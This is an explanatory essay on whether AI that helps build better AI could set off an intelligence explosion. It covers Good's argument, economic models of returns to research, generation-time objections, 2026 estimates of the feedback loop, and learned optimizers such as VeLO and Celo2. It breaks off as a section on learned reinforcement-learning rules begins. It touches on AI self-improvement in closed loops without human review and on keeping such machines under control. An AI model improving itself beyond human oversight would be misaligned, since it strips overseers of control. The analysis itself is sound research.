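# Whether self-improving AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, and what follows if it does not

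## The argument that AI research could feed on itself

Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps make better AI, which then contributes more to the next round. If the contribution grows fast enough, the result could be an intelligence explosion, in which AI compresses years of AI progress at the earlier pace into months or less. The idea goes back to the 1950s, when machines could do none of this work, but they now do a good deal of it. People disagree about whether the process sustains itself or slows down, since the easy improvements tend to come first and later ones take more effort to find.

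### How developers make a model

A modern AI model is a calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A language model takes in text and calculates, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Before training, the weights are random, so the probabilities are useless. Training improves the weights in small steps. The computer takes a batch of text, compares the model's predictions with the words that actually followed, and combines the errors into one number, the loss. It then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss. A rule called the optimizer determines how far to move each weight, and the computer repeats the process with the next batch. For the largest models, this takes weeks or months on many thousands of chips.

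This first stage, pre-training, produces a model that can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to be useful. In the next stage, post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers and then have it practice through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and its weights shift toward whatever it did in the attempts that scored well. Where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding, nobody has to grade the attempts by hand. The critic Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits this technique with several recent gains in both subjects. Finally, developers evaluate the model, usually on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

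All of this consumes compute, the computing power developers need to train and run models and test research ideas. Better methods achieve more with the same compute. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, define algorithmic efficiency as the amount of compute a model needs to reach a given level of performance. Tom Brown, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave an example in a video for investors, transcribed by the software developer Willison (2026). Suppose a model takes 100 units of compute to train. A discovery that acts as a fourfold "compute multiplier" lets the company train the same model with 25 units, or use all 100 to train a model that would once have needed 400. The gains from such discoveries build on one another, and according to Genewein and colleagues, most past gains came from many small changes, with few breakthroughs.

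Weston and Foerster (2025) point out in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that computers have found models' weights without human help for decades, while people have mostly decided everything else: the architecture (how the calculation is laid out), the training data, the objective, the update rule and the code. Recursive self-improvement would hand those decisions to AI as well.

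### What researchers do all day, and what AI does for them

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, is an attempt to list the tasks involved in AI research. It covers more than sixty, in six groups: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. Suppose a researcher suspects that deleting duplicate documents from the training text would improve a model. Someone has to decide that the idea deserves some compute. The researcher then designs a fair comparison, writes code to filter the text, and launches two small training runs that differ only in the filtering. Somebody watches the runs for crashes and sudden jumps in the loss. The researcher then compares the two models on benchmarks, works out whether the difference is real, and tells colleagues. If the gain holds up in larger models, the change goes into the next big training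 run, though many ideas do not get that far.

Epoch AI rates each task on a scale from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing; at 3, it does large chunks under close direction; and at 5, it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgment, and the group calls them quite subjective. But rating tasks separately avoids treating "AI research" as a single skill that a machine either has or lacks.

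OpenAI's usage records show which parts of AI research have shifted to AI. Most of this AI takes the form of agents, systems that run commands, read the results and continue until the task is finished. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's researchers used agents mainly to write research and infrastructure code in January 2026. By August, the agents' output had grown in every category, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, though high-level planning remained a minimal fraction. Agents by then ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. That figure measures running time, not useful work, and people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

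Some of this work requires no new ideas. *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement* gives the example of bugs in training code. Models often learn well enough despite them, so an AI that found and fixed them could speed up training. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the boundary in about the same place as OpenAI does. Claude, the company's model, wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged as of May 2026, and it can match or outperform skilled people at running well-specified experiments. People still choose the problems, judge whether to believe a result and decide when to give up on an approach.

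None of this shows how much faster the models themselves improve. An individual speed-up, the gain to one researcher working with AI, can be large while progress accelerates only a little, because researchers still have to wait for compute and someone still has to interpret the experiments. METR, an outside evaluator, tried to measure the acceleration of progress in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

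### Good's argument and its missing premise

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, put the idea in a few lines. A good enough machine, wrote Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, could go to work designing a better one, and at that point an "explosion" would clearly occur. The version that everyone quotes is by Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Laid out in steps, it runs:

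1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Therefore there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The condition is often left out when the sentence is quoted, but Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* includes it. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century.

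The third step follows from the first two. If people designed the machine, and the machine is a better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on their work, including its own design. The fourth step requires each better designer to improve its successor by enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding further improvements, a condition that Good left out.

Step 3 leaves open how much better each machine is than the last, and that determines whether improvement continues or levels off. Suppose the first machine is 10 percent better than its human designers, and every machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself. Improvement then has no limit. If rising difficulty instead makes each gain half the one before (10 percent, then 5, then 2.5, and so on), every machine still designs a better one, as Good said it would, but the series levels off about 21 percent above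 the human designers.

The philosopher David Chalmers called the missing premise the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in a designer's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes Chalmers calling this the key issue and restates it as a question about investment, asking whether a mind can keep getting returns when it puts its improvements back into improving itself. The outcome also depends on the generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one AI system to the better one it helps to build. If each generation brings a 10 percent gain, the result is an explosion when a generation takes a week, but much more ordinary growth when it takes three years.

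Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who popularized the term "recursive self-improvement", also proposed a "seed AI" that can produce an improved version of itself. Salvaggio describes this as the catalyst of an intelligence explosion. A seed AI could start out much less capable than Good's ultraintelligent machine, because it would only need to be good enough at improving AI.

### Learning from the record of many training runs

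A newer form of the argument starts from the fact that AI companies train many models. Each training run leaves a record of the inputs, the change in loss and the finished model's performance. A meta-model is a model trained on records from many runs so that it can design or train better models. In outline, developers would train many models with different data, architectures and optimizers, then train a meta-model on the results until it could tell promising recipes from poor ones. They would use it to train better models, including a better meta-model, then add the new runs to the record and repeat the process.

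The idea is attractive because a meta-model could in principle learn from all of a laboratory's experiments, including the failed ones. A researcher remembers only a few dozen experiments well, and much of what a laboratory learns from a failed run is never written down. But the argument relies on Good's missing premise and on two further conditions. Lessons from old runs, most of them small, have to hold for new and larger ones. There also have to be enough examples, and each new one means paying for another training run, whereas a language model can get its next example by training on another sentence.

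The meta-model comes in two forms. One is a learned training rule. Instead of writing the optimizer by hand, developers train a small network over many training runs until its changes to the weights lower the loss faster than the handwritten rule does. This learned optimizer could then help to train its own replacement, but it cannot propose a new source of data or detect that a benchmark is misleading. The other form is an AI researcher trained on many research tasks. This is usually a language model working as an agent, which practices tasks such as making training code run faster and is rewarded according to the result. Because it produces code and experiments, it can change any part of how a model is trained. The hard part is scoring its work, because a program can time a piece of code but nobody has a quick test for whether a research question was worth asking.

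Weston and Foerster list five things a system might learn to improve: its weights, its training data, its objective, its architecture and its overall code. Ordinary training improves only the weights, and a model that writes its own practice problems also improves its training data. Full recursive self-improvement covers all five, and in December 2025 they still called it a "theoretical vision". GV's *Recursive Superintelligence* sums up the case for self-improvement as "AI is code, and now AI can code." GV is a venture firm that has invested in the startup of that name. Its summary leaves out that a model also consists of data and weights, and that the code for a training run is useless without the compute to run it.

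There is also some evidence that learning from the record does not happen automatically. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes a failure called "scientific amnesia," in which a system's behavior improves from one research campaign to the next but no knowledge of method accumulates. A meta-model would have to correct this failure.

### Sorting the loops

The term "self-improvement" had come to be used very loosely, so Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, nearly three quarters of them posted in 2026. They sort the papers first by what the system improves.

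| What improves | What the system does | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior in use | Revises its answers, adapts its weights to the task at hand, or rewrites the instructions, code and memory around the model | 393 |
| The model, through training | Generates its own training data, problems or rewards and trains on them | 340 |
| The evaluator | Improves the tests and judges that define "better" | 318 |
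| The research process | Proposes hypotheses, runs experiments, discovers algorithms | 139 |

The other 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety. The rows differ in how long an improvement lasts. A revised answer is gone when the session ends, a change to the surrounding code can stay indefinitely, and a change to the weights stays in that model. The last row, which is the smallest of the four, is the only one where the gain routinely passes from one system to the next, and Good's argument is about this row.

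They also ask who checks the improvement. A person may review every change, as a programmer does with code that an AI suggests. Or an automatic signal, such as a test suite, may check the changes while people audit the outcome and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes with no human review. Nearly all the surveyed work uses the second arrangement. Weston and Foerster argue for "co-improvement", in which people stay involved by design and do the research together with AI. They think this would be both faster and safer than full autonomy.

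The distinction that matters most to Chen and colleagues is between bounded and open-ended self-refinement. A bounded system improves against a fixed external standard, while an open-ended one may also change the standard, which leaves no external way to tell whether it is still improving. Self-training works where answers can be checked and degrades where they cannot, and language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Builders have noticed this, and 31 of the 45 self-improving systems in the census in *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) work toward a target that a machine can check. Salvaggio's objection starts with the point that progress on tasks with checkable answers does not imply progress on the other abilities a self-improving system would need.

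The survey gives only a rough picture of published activity. One person did the sorting, the search terms shaped the proportions, and laboratories' unpublished work, which is probably the most advanced, is missing. Labels don't help either, because researchers use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) covers 114 studies that ran a working improvement loop and claimed an improvement. In 90 of them, the researchers describe their own system as recursive self-improvement. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that could design and develop its successor entirely on its own, and says that none exists yet.

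### Escape velocity and the two outcomes

People who expect an explosion sometimes say that AI will reach "escape velocity". The metaphor has no standard definition, but here it means the point past which AI's own contribution keeps progress accelerating without more people or hardware. The comparison with rockets is loose, since a rocket coasting above escape velocity keeps slowing down under gravity.

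Yudkowsky's comparison to a nuclear chain reaction is more accurate, though he offers it only as a simple process to think with. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in a pile of uranium and graphite. Its behavior depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. While *k* was below 1, the neutron count rose and then leveled off each time the group pulled the control rod out further. Once *k* passed 1, the count kept climbing. *k* reached only 1.0006, and the count doubled every two minutes because some of the neutrons were released late. If all the neutrons had been released immediately, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k*. An observer who saw only the first moments after a pull on the rod would have had trouble telling whether the rise would level off.

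Self-improving AI research could either accelerate or fade. If it fades, each improvement takes longer than the last, and the initial speed-up dies away. Progress may continue, but its pace again depends on how many people and how much hardware go into it. Yudkowsky calls the extreme case an "intelligence fizzle" and gives the reasoning behind it: on many computing problems, steady gains in performance take exponentially growing amounts of computing power, so an AI that reinvests its gains soon gets very little back. The opposing argument is that human evolution did not need exponentially more time to produce each large step in intelligence. Humans also could never use the gains from agriculture or science to give themselves bigger or faster brains, whereas an AI could do the equivalent. Economists distinguish the two outcomes by the returns to research, the number of times software efficiency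 doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

An accelerating loop would not accelerate forever. Genewein and colleagues describe the most dramatic case, hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. Mathematically, the quantity reaches infinity on a definite date. In finite systems, friction normally slows growth long before then, producing an S-shaped curve. The researchers write that the point at which friction would set in for AI research is unknown.

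## When a feedback loop accelerates and when it fades

Once AI does all the research on AI, the AI workforce grows with every improvement, and so does the difficulty of finding the next one. Progress accelerates if the workforce grows faster and fades if the difficulty does. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with a toy model. (Forethought is a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI.)

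Suppose a fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and it takes two papers to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months to write them. The chips can then run four researchers, and if the doubling after that takes 18 papers, they need four and a half months. Progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

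If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the second doubling takes three papers and a month and a half, the third takes just over a month, and every later doubling, however many there are, falls within the first eight months. In the case between these two, the number of papers needed doubles each time. The workforce doubles too, so every doubling takes two months and growth is exponential.

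### The condition, step by step

The same reasoning works however quickly research gets harder. Let S be software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a fixed stock of chips can do, and let R be the total research effort put into the software so far. The returns to research, r, are the number of times S doubles when R doubles.

1. S grows in proportion to R^r.
2. To double S once, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). At r = 1.2 the factor is 1.78, so a doubling takes new research equal to 78 percent of all the research before it.
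3. When the next doubling begins, R is already 2^(1/r) times as large. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last.
4. AI does all the research on fixed chips, so research effort per month is proportional to S. The workforce is twice as large as at the same point in the previous doubling.
5. Dividing the work by the workforce gives the time. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

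The table applies the formula to a loop whose first doubling takes one month.

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53 months | no limit |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months | no limit |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months | 9.2 months |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 3.4 months | 3.6 months |

Close to the threshold, r has little effect on how long the software takes to double in efficiency ten times, which makes it about a thousand times as efficient. Ten doublings take 11.8 months at r = 0.95, where the loop is fading, and 8.7 months at r = 1.05, where it is accelerating. Anyone living through one of these loops would have trouble telling which it was, and measurements of r are much too rough to separate the two values.

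The returns to research also don't determine how fast the loop runs at the start. Forethought expects the research workforce to jump when AI takes over the last human tasks, because the chips that train a leading model can run a huge number of copies of it. As a rough estimate, software efficiency might then double every one or two months instead of about every six. This jump would happen whether r is 0.7 or 1.9. A loop can therefore start very fast and still fade, so a burst of progress right after full automation would not prove that an explosion had begun.

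### When researchers get in each other's way

Step 4 treats twice as many researchers as twice as much research. In practice they duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. Most economic models of AI research start from an equation by the economist Charles Jones that allows for this:

improvement per month ∝ (researchers)^λ × S^(1 − β)

A λ below 1 means that crowding makes each added researcher contribute less, and a larger β means that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster. If the number of AI researchers is proportional to S, each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last, so doublings get shorter when λ is greater than β. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines r as λ/β, which matches the earlier r when λ = 1. Crowding leaves the threshold at r = 1 but weakens the acceleration above it. At r = 1.2 and λ =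 0.5, each doubling takes 0.94 times as long as the last, and infinitely many fit into 17.8 months, compared with 9.2 months when λ = 1.

Even a constant λ may be too generous an assumption, since it implies that software could improve arbitrarily fast with enough researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test the changes in sequence. Progress therefore also depends on what Trammell calls parallelization technology, the tools for dividing work among many researchers and combining the results. If these tools improve as fast as the workforce grows, r above 1 is still enough for an explosion. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster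 than the software improves, the explosion takes longer to arrive. If they improve no faster than the software, automation may raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely.

On this view, a measured r above 1 is necessary for a software explosion but may not be sufficient. An explosion may also depend on how many AI agents can work on a problem before extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, which nobody has measured. Trammell suggests measuring this by giving larger and larger teams of agents the same research problem for the same length of time.

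### Why the curve never reaches infinity

At r = 1.2, the first doubling takes 1 month and each later one takes 0.8909 times as long as the one before, so the next three take about 0.89, 0.79 and 0.71 months. Infinitely many doublings would take 1/(1 − 0.8909), or about 9.2, months in total. Taken literally, this calculation implies that the software becomes infinitely efficient a little over nine months after the loop starts.

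The arithmetic stops being realistic well before that point. The sixtieth doubling would take about 48 minutes and leave the software a quintillion times as efficient as it was at the start. But a chip can do only so much, however good its software. At that limit, more research would bring no further gain, so r would be zero. Before then, r has to fall below 1, after which the doublings get longer again. Forethought sees no good reason to think the limit is only slightly above the first AI systems that can do all the research, since humans are probably far from the most intelligent thing possible. But nobody knows how far above those systems it is, or how quickly r would fall on the way. These unknowns matter more than the date of the infinity, because the size of an explosion depends on how many doublings happen before r drops below 1.

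People have taken such dates literally before. Li and colleagues recall that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted this kind of curve to two thousand years of world population data. The curve reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026, but that date has passed and the population is still finite.

Li and colleagues also ask what happens if improvements arrive at random instead of smoothly. In their model, the threshold stays at r = 1, but the explosion could happen on a range of dates. Even for an observer who knows every parameter, predictions of the time left don't become more accurate, in relative terms, as the explosion approaches. Acceleration is also hard to detect early. Suppose each improvement raises software efficiency by 10 percent and r is about 1.39, their illustrative value. By their formula, an observer who saw every improvement arrive would need about 29 of them to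 tell acceleration from steady growth with a 5 percent error rate. By then the software would already be about 16 times as efficient. Real observers would know much less, because they see model releases and papers, which are a poor record of when each idea started to help.

### Ord's objection about generation time

The derivation assumes that every improvement starts helping immediately. In practice, developers have to put it into a new model, train the model and deploy it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects that this delay changes the mathematics. If each trip around the loop takes some fixed time, the curve has no vertical asymptote (no date at which it reaches infinity), however large the improvements. Only a finite number of generations can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total on that date is finite.

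Suppose each generation takes six months, and a system with capability A builds a successor with capability A + A². If the first system has a capability of 1, its successors have 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, and the last of these arrives after two and a half years. If capability instead grows continuously, at a rate of A² every six months, it reaches infinity after six months, when the step-by-step version has only reached 2.

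The step-by-step version still grows faster than any exponential, but capability is finite on every date. An exponential multiplies by the same factor every generation, whereas here the factor rises from 2 to 3, 7, 43 and 1,807. The number of digits roughly doubles each time, so the growth is doubly exponential. In continuous models, only a narrow range of equations gives this kind of growth, but Ord finds that with a fixed generation time it is the normal result whenever growth is faster than exponential. Li and colleagues confirm this for the loop derived above. With a fixed delay and r above 1, the total number of doublings is eventually multiplied by r during each delay. At r = 1.2, a loop that had completed 100 doublings would have completed about 120 one delay later, and about 144 after another.

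The curve reaches infinity only if generation times shrink toward zero quickly enough. If generations take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit and the curve never reaches infinity. When generation times shrink fast enough, the improvements don't need to grow, and adding 1 to A each generation is enough. Ord cites an early example from Ray Solomonoff in 1985. If AI researchers doubled the speed of computers in two years, they would then run twice as fast and make the next doubling in one year, the one after in six months, and so on, reaching infinity after four years.

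Ord considers it very unlikely that real generation times could shrink to zero. AI can rewrite the code around a model in seconds, but better pre-training takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines might take decades. The result might be a growth curve in four phases:

- steady exponential growth at the speed of human research
- acceleration, while AI drives the generation time down
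- a much faster exponential, once the generation time can fall no further
- a plateau

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, points out that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily make the next generation take less time.

Ord's objection rules out the asymptote but not an intelligence explosion. A fixed generation time slows the growth without stopping it, as the late neutrons did in Fermi's pile. In the example, capability still rises more than three-million-fold in two and a half years, and Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year.

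The objection also affects what measurements can prove. Suppose a capability score grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. Economic models with a fixed exponent would treat that as the start of a curve that reaches infinity. But if the growth rate just kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, the score would be about 310 times its starting value after a year and would never become infinite. More generally, no stretch of data can settle whether a process has an asymptote, because that depends on how it behaves all the way up. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point as λ/β.)

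### Before AI does all the research

People still do part of the work, so r above 1 is not yet the right test. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, extend it to partial automation. They ask what it would take to reach escape velocity, with no growth in people or hardware. Their answer uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1 percent change in another. Three numbers, multiplied together, have to exceed 1:

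- the returns to research, r
- the elasticity of research effort to AI capability
- the elasticity of AI capability to software efficiency

When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort rises in proportion to software efficiency. The two elasticities then multiply to 1, and the condition reduces to r > 1. When people still do some of the research, effort rises by less. If doubling software efficiency increases total research effort by 41 percent, the elasticities multiply to one half, and r has to exceed 2. The loop could therefore sustain itself before full automation if r is high enough, but even full automation would not be enough if r is below 1.

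*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) expresses a similar threshold as a reproduction number, like the number of people each infected person infects. The number is the boost that an improvement gives to later research, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. Only improvements that are incorporated into the next system count, so an idea that fails evaluation or goes unused adds nothing. In the basic version of the model, extra money, chips and researchers speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, so fast progress doesn't prove that a loop is sustaining itself. A loop that has just passed the threshold may also look ordinary for a while.

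Two laboratories can also sustain the loop together when neither could alone. Suppose each has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own work and gains another 0.4 from the other's discoveries. Their combined reproduction number is then 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1.

### Where the loop stands in 2026

To estimate the strength of the loop today, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They put r at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, assuming it helps as much as doubling training compute. With those numbers, the loop sustains itself when each extra point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus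 4.7, so to sustain the loop, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15 percent more productive.

They put the actual gain at about 9 percent per point, which compounds to a fourfold gain over 16 points. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent. Measured gains in engineering productivity were not clearly above zero then, and in 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

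Even 9 percent is probably too high as an average for the period. The researchers think the engineers overestimated their gains, and research as a whole speeds up less than individual engineers do. But the gain per point seems to be rising, so the average could be well below the threshold while the newest models are much closer to it.

The result also depends heavily on r. The economists list one estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still tripled, that would put r at about 2 and lower the threshold to around 7 percent, below the 9 percent they calculate. But inputs may now be growing faster too. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, which would lower r and raise the threshold again. In a METR note on the work, two of the nine economists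 describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation is therefore most useful for showing which numbers to collect, and is weak evidence that the loop is safely below the threshold.

A feedback loop that passes the threshold may later fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of training than with others, which could produce growth spurts. Suppose AI can reduce the cost of steps that make up half the cost of a training run but cannot improve the rest. Even if AI makes those steps free, the run still costs half as much as before, so efficiency only doubles. Further gains then depend on improving the other half. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. The loop might also accelerate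 only in narrow abilities, such as optimizing code, while AI's progress in most other work continues at its earlier pace.

More research funding could strengthen the loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) combines feedback within research with an economic loop, in which better AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, the loops' strengths add up. At 9 percent per point, the research loop has a strength of about 0.56, so the economic loops would have to supply another 0.44 for progress to accelerate. That acceleration would rely on buying more hardware, so it would not count as escape velocity in the strict sense. Cunningham and colleagues leave economic feedback out of their estimate, partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

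## Training many models to learn how to train: learned optimizers and learning rules

Learned training rules are a simple place to look for a self-sustaining loop, because they are themselves tools for training models. Google researchers built two large ones, the optimizer VeLO in 2022 and DiscoRL, a rule for learning by trial and error, in 2025. Both beat hand-designed rules on many tests, but neither started such a loop.

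### Replacing a formula with a network

An optimizer uses the gradient for each weight, which is how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased. The simplest optimizer moves each weight in the direction opposite to its gradient.

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

At a learning rate of 0.01, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 2 becomes 0.48. A weight with a gradient of 0.002 moves a thousand times less, even if it needs to change just as much. Adam, a formula from 2014 that is still widely used, corrects for this. It divides a running average of each weight's gradient by that gradient's typical size, so the two weights move about equally far. People still have to choose the learning rate, and usually a schedule for lowering it during the run.

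In a learned optimizer, a small neural network calculates the change to each weight from its gradient and other information. Training this network takes two nested loops. The inner loop trains a small model from scratch with the current optimizer and records the final loss. The outer loop then adjusts the optimizer so that the next models finish with a lower loss.

The outer loop requires the most compute. Using calculus to trace the effect of one setting through thousands of training steps tends to give unstable results, so VeLO's developers used a cruder method. They trained one model with a small random change added to the optimizer's settings and another with the same change subtracted, then compared the results. Each comparison takes two complete training runs and gives only a noisy estimate of which direction is better, so the outer loop has to average a great many of them.

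### What VeLO could and could not train

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, ran these loops at a scale nobody had tried before. They generated training tasks by randomly choosing a type of model, its dimensions and a dataset. The tasks included training image classifiers, small language models and other learned optimizers, and each outer step combined results from 10,000 to 40,000 tasks. The work took about four weeks on up to 4,000 TPUs (Google's AI chips), or roughly 4,000 TPU-months. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, estimate that this was about ten times the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model.

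VeLO beat Adam on all 83 test tasks, each small enough to finish on one chip within an hour, even though Adam had a learning rate tuned to each task and VeLO had no tuning. On about half of the tasks, Adam needed more than 40,000 steps to match what VeLO reached in 10,000. On more than 85 percent of them, a single VeLO run beat the best of 1,000 runs with a more elaborate version of Adam.

VeLO's advantage disappeared on larger models. It fell behind at around 500 million weights. Almost all the models in its training tasks were less than a twentieth of that size. Metz and colleagues also used VeLO to train a language model with 8 billion weights, but training was unstable. The result was worse than with Adafactor, a standard optimizer that they had not tuned, even though the VeLO run used four times as much text per step.

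On a model that predicts the energies of crystals, 46,000 steps with VeLO beat 184,000 steps with the usual optimizer. But VeLO had never been trained on runs of more than 200,000 steps, and beyond that length its results got worse in absolute terms. In one reinforcement-learning test, a simulated four-legged robot trained with VeLO learned only to stand still.

An outside test was less favorable. In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers, all at their default settings, on four standard training problems. VeLO reached the lowest training loss on one of the four and was not faster overall. It also needed tuning after all. VeLO requires the planned number of training steps in advance. On one problem it reached the target loss in time only when given the full number, and on another only when given three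 quarters of it. Rezk and colleagues suspect that the original 83 tasks favored VeLO because they resembled its training tasks.

### Using VeLO to train another VeLO

Programmers have long used a compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, to compile its own next version. Metz and colleagues wanted to use optimizers the same way. Their optimizer, VeLO, trains neural networks and is itself a neural network, so in principle it should be able to train its successor.

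On small versions of the problem, VeLO trained simple learned optimizers about as well as tuned Adam, and occasionally better, though in one case training broke down. VeLO's developers then repeated its full training on about 4,000 machines, using VeLO to train the new optimizer. The new optimizer improved quickly for about 500 steps, and then training diverged. When they substituted an older and simpler design, VeLO kept improving it, and they called this result promising. But they concluded that self-improving optimizers were out of reach, because training an optimizer was too unlike the tasks VeLO had learned from.

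This is the closest the method came to recursive self-improvement, but even a stable run would not have shown much acceleration. Metz and colleagues had already used Adam to train such optimizers, so if VeLO only matches Adam at that job, it would not produce the second generation any sooner.

### Much cheaper optimizers

Later researchers greatly reduced the compute needed to train a learned optimizer. *Celo* (2025) describes one that took 24 GPU-hours to train (GPUs are the other common type of AI chip), using a small fixed set of tasks and a better design. But it did not generalize to large models. Moudgil and colleagues attribute this to Celo learning when to take large and small steps as well as which way to go. Their next optimizer, Celo2, learns only the update rule and leaves the step size to the user, so a person has to tune the learning rate again.

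Training Celo2 took 4.5 GPU-hours on four image-recognition tasks, with pictures shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. Celo2 then trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than any model used in its own training, and did better than both VeLO and AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Part of this success comes from human design, since Celo2 includes a step from Muon, a hand-designed optimizer from 2024, and uses AdamW for some of the weights.

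*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) addresses the tendency of learned optimizers to fail in the later stages of long runs. If every inner run starts from random weights, the optimizer is trained mostly on the easy early stage and little on the later ones. The paper's method, ELO, saves models partway through training and restarts from there. To keep this stable, ELO first trains the optimizer to imitate AdamW or Muon, then gradually shifts to training it to outperform them. An optimizer with Celo2's design, trained with ELO, beat Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights.

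The least compute-intensive of these optimizers took less than one GPU-hour. In *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026) built a network that controls the mix of recent and older gradients. On a language model with 4.4 million weights, it reached a loss 8.4 percent lower than Adam did at its default settings. On a model about 25 times larger, the two optimizers reached the same loss to three decimal places.

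| Optimizer | Cost of training it | Largest language model tested | Result on that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO (Metz and colleagues) | about 4,000 TPU-months | 8 billion weights | worse than untuned Adafactor |
| Celo2 (Moudgil and colleagues) | 4.5 GPU-hours | 1.3 billion | better than AdamW, competitive with Muon |
| ELO with Celo2's design (Huang and colleagues) | under 7 GPU-hours | 1.3 billion | better than AdamW, worse than Muon |
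| Gradient mixing (Choi and colleagues) | 0.87 GPU-hours | 110 million | level with Adam |

Four thousand TPU-months is nearly 3 million chip-hours. Even allowing for differences between chips, the compute needed to train a useful learned optimizer fell by a factor of hundreds of thousands in about three years. But human researchers achieved this reduction, and Huang and colleagues ran their outer loop with AdamW rather than an earlier learned optimizer. Learned optimizers also had to compete with the better formulas people kept inventing by hand, and at 1.3 billion weights Muon was still ahead of ELO.

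### A learning rule discovered by a population of agents

In reinforcement learning, a learning rule determines how an agent's weights change in response to its rewards. DQN, a well-known rule, trains the agent to predict how much reward each action will eventually bring. Its designers chose what the agent should predict and wrote the equation for correcting those predictions.

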